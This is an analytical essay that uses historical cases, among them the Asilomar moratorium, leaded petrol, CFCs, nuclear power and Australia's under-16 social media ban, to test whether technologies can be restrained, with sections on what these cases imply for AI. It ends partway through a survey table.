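Anyone who says that nobody can stop a technology is partly making a claim about the past, so historical cases can test it. The cases that matter are those of restraint, which means delaying, limiting or giving up a technology that some actor could have pursued with gain. Scholars have drawn up long lists of abandoned technologies. But even a firm believer in inevitability expects people to drop machines that don't work or don't pay, so a case counts against the inevitability claim only if it passes three tests:

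- Feasibility: the technology worked, or probably would have worked with more effort.
- Gain: a particular person, company or government stood to benefit by going ahead.
- Motive: people stopped because they worried about harm, not because of cost, failure or a better rival.

### Two collections of cases

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks restraint is more common than people suppose. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), he defines it as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, from deployment if not from development. His list of examples is much broader. It includes long delays that nobody chose, such as the five thousand years that weavers worked before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and projects that governments dropped, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains and an early Soviet computer network. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better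 than one would predict from self-interest and better than people at the time often expected.

Many of Maas's examples fail the tests. Nobody refused to build a flying shuttle, for example. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, not because they worried about harm. Maas says electric cars lost out after the 1900s because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time are a simpler explanation. He calls these "candidate cases" and admits that it is hard to find out why people gave up a technology.

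AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Its page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated: solar geoengineering, human challenge trials and nuclear power, which many countries restrained only after building it. A longer list of cases that the group has not examined includes airships and the genetic engineering of humans.

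In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. Its biggest doubt is that society might have gained a trillion dollars from a technology while no single company or government could have collected more than a small part of it.

Applied strictly, the three tests leave few clean cases:

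| Case | Feasible? | Did someone stand to gain? | Did concern about harm stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some months |
| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Partly | Doubtful | Partly |
| Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes | Often | Yes | Rarely |
| Solar geoengineering | Probably | Probably, but far less than the world | Yes |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 | Yes, but perhaps not in time | Yes | Largely |
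| Heritable gene editing since 2018 | Yes, though not safely | A few people | Yes |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Yes | Little, in peacetime | No |

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg postponed it because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe. By 1973, though, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and another of Berg's students had cloned animal DNA in bacteria.

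Some of their colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and its president turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in the journal *Science*. According to *Trust in Science*, they asked researchers to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Many scientists protested, and nobody had the power to enforce the request. But the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium, which it calls the first voluntary one in the history of science.

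In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued those rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments required stricter precautions, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and exit showers. They also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The rules banned some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke them. Congress passed no law to control the research, though the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance in 1977.

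The pause in recombinant DNA research passes all three tests: the technique worked, people could see money in it, and concern about harm, rather than cost, caused the pause. As Yi (2025) describes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Stanford filed for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibitions on research when they face new dangers.

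But the moratorium lasted only seven months, and the scientists who called for it meant it to be temporary. Alexander Capron, who attended Asilomar, recalled in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that participants were mostly excited about doing the work. Yi notes that a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. The NIH guidelines allowed for changes as researchers learned more, and within a few years experience had shown the dangers to be small. Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can delay a technology, but the scientists there never tried to abandon this one.

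Berg doubted that others could repeat Asilomar. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), he explained that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before lasting opposition could form. Later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, involved economic self-interest and moral conflicts that no conference could resolve. He overstated the contrast on economic interest, since Yi shows that he already knew about Stanford's efforts to get a patent. The contrast is stronger on moral conflict, because everyone at Asilomar wanted the research to go ahead eventually.

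### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing an airliner to fly at more than twice the speed of sound. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s, reports that the aircraft industry and the aviation agencies were convinced that supersonic airliners were the next inevitable advance. They also feared losing the market to the Soviet Union, or to Britain and France, which were developing Concorde together. Officials seemed to realise that the aircraft was premature, but they saw no way out of the competition.

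Kennedy named three dangers that might justify stopping the supersonic airliner program: technical failure, poor economics and public disturbance from the sonic boom, a shock wave heard on the ground all along the flight path. All three came about. Boeing designed wings that could swing back in flight, then found them too heavy. Its replacement design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target. The added weight also strengthened the expected boom, which averaged 2 pounds per square foot, above the cruising limit of 1.5.

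In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had tested weaker sonic booms, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot, over Oklahoma City eight times a day for five months. Afterwards 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained. In 1968 the director of the supersonic airliner project predicted that "people will come to accept the sonic boom". He was relying on what psychologists call rationalisation, but his prediction was never tested because the airliner was never built.

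William Shurcliff, who helped to run a physics laboratory near Boston, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. He ran it from home and posted newsletters to about 4,000 members. In 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the planned American supersonic airliner, and both were unfavourable. One found that the expected foreign competition wasn't materialising, because Concorde's prospects were in doubt. Nixon continued the project anyway, to keep the United States in the lead. The Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding it in 1970, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). In March 1971 the House rejected the funding by 215 votes to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46, despite pressure from the administration, unions and industry, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Senate Defeats SST*. Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers.

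The American supersonic airliner is a weaker example of a technology being held back than it looks. The government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it, but the research institute whose market estimates Kennedy used had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Boeing didn't continue with its own money, which suggests it saw little to gain. Later attempts had the same problem. According to Air & Space's *Why We Don't Have an SST*, another American programme ended in 1998 after Boeing judged that a supersonic airliner could not be as quiet and economical as the best ordinary ones.

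Cost and concern about harm are hard to separate for supersonic airliners, because noise limits reduce the routes they can fly and so make them less profitable. The FAA's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over American land was a clearer act of restraint, and it lasted more than fifty years. In July 2026 the agency proposed to lift the ban for aircraft whose boom does not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground (*FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*, The National Law Review, 2026). That is less than a tenth of the pressure Oklahoma City experienced.

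*The Supersonic Transport* gives Shurcliff more credit than anyone else for keeping supersonic airliners from flying over the United States. He may deserve it, but the project's cancellation doesn't show how much his campaign achieved. A reader's comment on the forum post *Efficacy of AI Activism* explains why. If the project had a 60 per cent chance of cancellation without any protest, the protesters may have raised that chance only to 80 per cent, adding 20 points rather than the full 40, and the cancellation would still have depended partly on luck.

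### Weapons that governments gave up

Maas reports that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so at least 22 programmes ended without a lasting arsenal, though some hardly got beyond discussion.

Sweden had the scientists and reactors to make a nuclear bomb, and worked towards one after 1945. It gave up in the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programs under pressure from the United States, which could threaten to withdraw its protection.

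The governments in these cases were able to build the weapons and evidently saw something to gain from them, but most of the cases are not clear examples of moral restraint. Swedish campaigners, including women in the governing party, raised moral objections, but Swedish officials also doubted that a small arsenal would make the country safer. South Africa's leaders wanted to end their isolation, and the Soviet threat had faded. These cases disprove the idea that any state able to build a powerful weapon will do so, but they don't show that states often give one up out of concern for the people it might kill.

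Other weapons on Maas's list had doubtful military use. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but no general had a target that required it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also dropped plans for radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive dust, though an army that wanted to hold the ground afterwards would have had military reasons to avoid them.

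### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most often by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that this would cost 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and bring the world benefits of 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone would have a net gain of only about 10 billion dollars a year, so the temptation for any one government is a hundredth to a thousandth of the temptation for the world as a whole.

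Opposition to solar geoengineering has worked mainly by preventing research. Until 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen argued for studying it, and by 2009 the number had passed 50 a year. Most climate scientists remained opposed, and funding agencies followed their advice. Two outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles have been proposed since 2010, and neither went ahead. The better known was a Harvard project. A Swedish space company called off its test flight over Sweden in 2021 after objections from the Saami, an indigenous people of the region.

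Governments say they can't deploy the method until someone has shown that it is safe, and opponents block the experiments that might show it. As a result, nobody can be sure that the method passes the feasibility test. Heninger thinks its risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but this can't be confirmed without the experiments. The motive test is easier to apply, since opponents say they object because the method could harm the climate and lead governments to stop cutting emissions.

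The restraint isn't complete, and it may not last. Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports a handful of small outdoor experiments across all kinds of geoengineering. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. Global warming is still mild compared with what many models project, so the temptation to use geoengineering could still grow.

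### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a possible vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. This takes about two months, whereas an ordinary trial has to wait for enough people to fall ill. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine this way on an eight-year-old boy in 1796. In the twentieth century, doctors infected prisoners and disabled children. After a series of scandals, Congress required ethics committees to review research on people in 1974.

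Institutional review boards, the committees that approve studies, take the blame if a study goes wrong and get little credit if it succeeds. Heninger argues in *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) that this makes them cautious. In 2020 about 38,000 people volunteered for Covid-19 challenge trials, and either Pfizer or Moderna might have earned billions more by having a vaccine two months sooner. The first such trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

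Heninger estimates that getting trial results two months earlier would have saved between 90,000 and 110,000 American lives by one method, and about 20,000 by another. Both figures assume that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. But he says preparation takes at least eight months. If it had begun in January, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, a two-month trial would have ended in November, when the ordinary trials produced their results. His faster plan would save six months by skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to people sick with Covid-19, but he calls it very speculative.

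Concern about harm was one reason for the delay. Critics called the proposed trials unethical, although *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically* later found the risks clearly acceptable for eligible participants. But ethics committees have slowed such trials without stopping them, and Heninger doesn't claim otherwise. Researchers used challenge trials in developing the malaria vaccine R21, as Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* points out. They start about 30 new ones a year, according to an expert quoted by PharmaVoice. That is about 2 per cent of all infectious disease studies.

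### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child's descendants also inherit the change. CRISPR, which researchers introduced in 2012 as a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made this feasible. The first response followed the pattern of the 1970s. *Trust in Science* describes informal discussions, then a published call to ban certain uses, then a larger conference.

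One scientist ignored the restraint on heritable human gene editing. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in Nature for a moratorium on any attempt to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. That December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. The organisers of an international summit in 2023 said heritable editing was still unacceptable. No other births are publicly known.

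He Jiankui's experiment showed that embryo editing was feasible but not that it was safe, since edits can miss their target or reach only some of an embryo's cells. Scientists and governments have held back for fear of harming the children and their descendants. Editing also offers little benefit to most couples who carry a genetic disease, because they can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Demand could grow if parents came to want taller or cleverer children. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

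### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Maas's list also includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* made the story famous. It describes how Japan went back to the sword after using guns in huge numbers.

Historians have since disputed much of this. The shoguns licensed gunmakers and restricted who could own a gun, but they didn't ban guns outright. David Howell, a historian of the period, has described how farmers kept many of them to drive animals off their crops. Samurai had less use for guns because the country was at peace, and the shoguns restricted guns to stay in power rather than to spare the victims. On this evidence the case fails both the gain test and the motive test. Japan also had few foreign enemies until American warships arrived in 1853, and it rearmed quickly after that.

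### Secret programmes and lost records

A government can publicly give up a technology and keep developing it in secret. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the cause in 1992. AI Impacts names the programme as its best example of a government secretly doing something most people consider unethical.

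The Soviet case also weakens the best example of restraint, the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. That year, Soviet officials set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug business and used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. Berg writes that everyone observed the moratorium, but he can vouch only for scientists who worked in the open. Treaties and norms still had some effect, since the United States did destroy its stock of biological weapons.

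Maas raises a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to prevent better than the ones nobody built. When a government drops a project, people also tend to assume that it could never have worked. He therefore thinks his survey probably undercounts cases of restraint. He may be right, but nobody can count the missing cases, and some of them would fail the same tests as the ones he found. An unbuilt technology also keeps the reputation its promoters gave it, so giving it up looks like a larger sacrifice than it was.

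### Conditions that AI lacks

Maas doesn't think that these cases make restraint easy for AI. He names several conditions that helped people to hold back other technologies and that he considers weak or missing for AI:

- a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way;
- a single institution with firm control of the technology;
- public aversion.

He adds that AI also lacks many of the features that made international bans on some weapons possible.

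The American airliner met the first two conditions. Boeing had nothing to sell until the aircraft flew, and Congress could end the project by cutting one budget. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while developing the next, and several of them compete using private money. Public aversion to AI, however, may have changed since Maas wrote in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

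AI Impacts sees further obstacles to restraining AI. Climate scientists could keep geoengineering off the agenda while the field was tiny, but thousands of people have already built careers in AI. Data centres would also be much harder to inspect than nuclear power plants. Most important, the harm from most technologies grows with the number of users, so partial restraint does some good. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint that one developer ignored might achieve very little.

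The group suggests considering something like ethics committees for AI safety, though it is unsure whether AI regulators would have the same incentives. Members of ethics committees don't profit from the research they approve, so they can refuse it even when billions of dollars are at stake. They are often too cautious, which may have led to deaths during the pandemic. But a company that both builds an AI system and decides whether it is safe is biased toward approving it.

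## Technologies restrained after they were adopted

Governments have restrained technologies already in wide use many times, but usually late. Doing so means changing or taking away something that people have bought and often earn a living from. The biologists who paused their work on recombinant DNA in 1974 did not face this difficulty, because they had no factories, customers or shareholders to consider.

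In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such restraint comes late. People can easily change a young technology, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify interfering. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

### The Collingridge dilemma

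Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the petrol. By the time everybody could see these problems, whole cities relied on cars. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge blamed entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing one means changing many. Hughes's technological momentum is a similar idea, but Collingridge was more interested in how entrenchment combines with ignorance of a technology's effects.

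Taken alone, the dilemma could support technological determinism, since it seems to leave no good moment to act. Collingridge thought there was a way out, which was to expect mistakes and prefer technologies that let people find them quickly and correct them cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they study his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few very large ones.

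Croy objects that flexibility costs money. Someone who knew nothing about the harms to come would not know how much flexibility to pay for, and might as well choose a design at random. But people are rarely that ignorant. Engineers in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. Croy therefore recommends developing several designs and making sure that some are easy to correct.

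If ignorance is the main obstacle to early restraint, people would restrain a technology sooner when they knew its dangers from the start. Some people warned early about the dangers of textile machinery, leaded petrol and nuclear power. For car design, CFCs and social media, the important evidence came after the products had millions of users.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They could see the harm for themselves. In Yorkshire the shearing frame was replacing croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand. In Nottinghamshire the knitting frame was more than 200 years old, and knitters objected mainly to how employers used it. Some employers had untrained workers make cheap stockings from cloth knitted on wide frames and cut to shape, which pushed down pay across the trade.

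Both groups also turned to the law. The croppers relied on old statutes against finishing machines, but Parliament repealed those statutes in 1809. In 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the knitting trade, but the House of Lords rejected it. Mill owners argued that machines made cloth cheaper and that foreign rivals would take the trade if Britain held back, much as American executives now argue about China.

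In 1812, Parliament made breaking frames punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the counties where the Luddites were active. In April, Luddites failed to take a fortified mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, and weeks later some of them murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. The movement faded after a raid on a Loughborough lace factory in 1816, though the factory's owner moved his business to Devon.

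*Resistance is futile, or is it?* (Josty, 2026) notes that the machinery the Luddites opposed eventually came into widespread use. The Luddites were nevertheless right about their own prospects. The economic historian Robert Allen has estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Parliament later restrained the factories but not the machines. From 1833, inspectors enforced limits on children's working hours, which changed the effects of the technology without slowing its spread.

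### Leaded petrol

Josty also writes that people discovered the harm of leaded petrol "only later", which is at least partly wrong. In December 1921 engineers at General Motors, led by Thomas Midgley, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and American public health officials wrote to one another and to the industry about their worries in 1922, before the fuel went on sale. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after handling the additive, some in violent delirium, and dozens fell ill.

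The US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline in May 1925, and the makers suspended sales. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust would spread lead through the streets. An executive of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, called it a gift from God. A government committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended more research. Sales resumed in 1926.

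The industry did most of that research itself. For about forty years, the leading authority on lead and health was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the additive's makers helped fund. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that small amounts do no harm, and that critics should produce evidence of injury before anyone restricted the fuel. Critics had little evidence from other sources because his laboratory did so much of the research.

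The turning point came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to measure the age of the Earth. He found industrial lead contaminating nearly every sample he took, and in 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people naturally would. The industry attacked his findings, but it also faced new limits on air pollution. To meet them, carmakers planned to fit catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, and lead ruins these converters. General Motors, which had helped create leaded petrol, therefore needed unleaded petrol.

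In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, and in 1976 the Ethyl Corporation lost its lawsuit against the order. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37 per cent while the use of lead in petrol fell by roughly half. These parallel declines were the best evidence yet that exhaust was poisoning ordinary people, and they existed only because the cuts had begun. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. Small aircraft with piston engines still use leaded fuel.

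Leaded petrol doesn't fit Collingridge's account well. In 1925 only a few American companies made the additive, few engines needed it, and GM's engineers knew that mixing alcohol into petrol also prevented knock. The critics couldn't prove that the traces of lead in exhaust would hurt people in the street. They knew enough to justify proper independent research, and perhaps a ban until it was finished, but the government put the burden of proof on them.

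Leaded petrol is the strongest counterexample to the claim that nobody can reverse the adoption of a technology. Drivers all over the world used it, and now no country sells it for cars.

### Nuclear power

Governments regulated civilian nuclear power from the beginning, because it came out of a weapons programme and people knew that radiation could kill. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study estimating that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. The industry replied that such an accident was extremely unlikely. In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists claimed that nobody had shown that emergency cooling systems would work. A large government study estimated in 1975 that a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill a large number of Americans as falling meteorites were.

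By then the public argument had changed. In a 1989 paper, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how American television news, news magazines, cartoonists and columnists had presented nuclear power since 1945. They sorted the material into "packages", each a central idea with its own images and slogans. Until the late 1960s, a package called "progress" had almost no competition. Its central idea was that nuclear technology could destroy, but would bring abundance if used peacefully. When the Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, the national press paid little attention, and journalists had no rival package to explain why it mattered.

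The anti-nuclear movement and the energy crisis of the 1970s produced rival accounts of nuclear power. Some stressed energy independence, while others said that the industry was answerable to no one or that reactors cost too much. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but this time journalists already had several ways to interpret such an accident. One account, "runaway", presented nuclear power as a force that people had unleashed and could no longer control. Its tone was more resigned than protesting, which made it similar to the claim that AI is inevitable.

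Gamson and Modigliani treated news coverage and public opinion as parallel processes, and didn't argue that the media simply caused opinion to turn. In their view, people combine what they read with their own experience and what their friends say. They also thought that polls asking only "for or against" hid a good deal of ambivalence. Their evidence supports the modest claim that an accident does more to change a technology's fortunes when people already have a way to interpret it.

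In November 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent not to switch on a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactors closed by 1990. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. France went on building reactors through the 1980s and still gets most of its electricity from them. The United States imposed no general ban, but utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors.

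#### When restraint costs more than it saves

Much of this restraint probably did more harm than good. AI Impacts estimates that limits on nuclear power have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. When reactors don't run, utilities usually burn more coal or gas, and smoke from coal kills people every year. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's reactor closures had led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. A group of United Nations agencies and governments concluded in 2005 that Chernobyl, by far the worst reactor accident, might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Other estimates are several times higher, but at 1,100 a year, the extra deaths in Germany would still match most of them within a few decades.

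AI Impacts adds that restraint can stop a technology from improving. Until around 1970, the cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity fell by a steady fraction each time the world's capacity doubled, as later happened with solar panels. With fewer plants to build and less freedom to try small designs, engineers learned less about making reactors cheap or safe, and the high cost then became another reason not to build them.

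AI Impacts says that safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, but this probably overstates the rules' effect. High interest rates, slower growth in demand and badly managed projects also raised costs. Costs rose in France too, where the state wanted reactors and standardised their design. Even if the rules explain only part of the increase, they made plants much more expensive.

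Deaths from nuclear accidents carry more political weight than deaths from coal pollution. Someone who dies of lung disease in a coal-burning region never learns that a reactor might have saved him, so nobody campaigns on his behalf. A nuclear accident is easier to campaign about because it has a name, a date and an evacuation zone. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and that much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish reactors, although it was at least as good a reason to design them properly.

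### Car safety

People knew from the beginning that cars killed, but they learned only later that a car's design could decide whether its occupants survived. In 1937 Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired the faces of crash victims, published a paper on their injuries, and he urged carmakers to pad their dashboards. Five years later Hugh DeHaven showed that people had survived falls of 50 feet or more when something spread the force of landing over their bodies, and he argued that vehicles could spread the force of a crash in the same way.

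Carmakers replied that drivers caused crashes, and called for better driving and better roads. When Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards for its 1956 models, Chevrolet outsold it, and the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. That was too strong, since many buyers had chosen the safety options, but no company wanted to be the first to raise its prices for everyone.

Ralph Nader, then an unknown young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He accused the car industry of knowing how to prevent injuries and declining to do it. The book opened with the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension, he said, could make it skid and overturn. General Motors hired private detectives to look for something discreditable about him. In March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee on live television, and by September Congress had passed a law,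 with no votes against it in either house, allowing the government to set safety standards for new cars.

American roads have become much safer since then, though not only because of the law. In 1966, 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven, and the rate is now less than a quarter of that. But it had already fallen from about 24 in 1921, as roads and drivers improved. Government researchers estimated in 2015 that safety technologies had saved about 613,000 American lives since 1960. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that drivers who feel safer take more risks, which would cancel some of the benefit, but few researchers now think this effect cancels most of it.

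Nader was also less accurate about the Corvair than about the car industry. In 1972 the new safety agency tested the car and found that it handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. The agency soon went further than the public would accept when it required that 1974 models not start until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers were furious, and Congress banned the requirement within months. Americans accepted seat belts as equipment long before most of them accepted being required to wear them.

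### CFCs

Thomas Midgley, who had developed leaded petrol, also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. They were much safer than the gases then used in refrigerators, which were poisonous or flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, foam and aerosol cans, and nobody could see or smell any harm in them.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, dismissed the theory as science fiction, but the company promised to stop making CFCs if reliable evidence showed that they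 were dangerous.

Many American consumers switched to sprays with pumps or other propellants, which were often cheaper, before the government banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators because no available substitute worked as well. Official estimates of the danger also kept changing. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, but in 1984 it predicted only 2 to 4 per cent. DuPont stopped most of its work on substitutes around 1980.

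In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Scientists had not predicted this from their models. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve the production of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over the next few months, after the signing. DuPont, which by then expected to sell the replacements, announced in March 1988 that it would stop producing CFCs. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban and provided money to help poorer countries comply.

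Josty calls the Montreal Protocol one of the most successful treaties in history, and every country has ratified it. The ozone layer over Antarctica should recover by about 2066. But the gases that replaced CFCs turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC, which other researchers traced largely to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery, which suggests that monitoring works when anyone in the world can sample the air.

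Governments made the deepest cuts producers could manage while the science was still unsettled, and tightened the limits as it improved, whereas on Collingridge's account they should have waited until they could see the consequences. In his terms, the protocol was easy to correct, because the parties had agreed from the start to review the limits regularly.

### Social media

Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 and over in 2006. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression", and in 2017 Tristan Harris criticized technology companies in a TED talk. The companies answered that they connected people and that studies showed only weak links between their products and unhappiness. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal research showing that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

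Australia went further than any other democracy in restricting children's use of social media, with a ban for under-16s. According to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*, the idea came from Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose wife urged him to act. Bereaved parents gave the campaign its force. One of them, Wayne Holdsworth, has spoken to more than a hundred schools about his teenage son, who took his own life in 2023 after a criminal blackmailed him with a photograph. Parliament passed the law on 29 November 2024 with support from both main parties, and it came into force on 10 December 2025.

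The law requires ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. It sets no penalty for children or parents. In January 2026 the regulator, eSafety, announced in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) that companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these must have been second accounts or unused ones.

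#### The first evidence from Australia

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is the first official evaluation. The regulator surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the law took effect, and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026.

| Per cent | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10–15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4 | 42.1 |
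| Children who say most people their age use social media | 85.1 | 74.0 |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3 | 36.3 |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6 | 17.3 |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Parents who support the limit | 68.6 | 68.1 |

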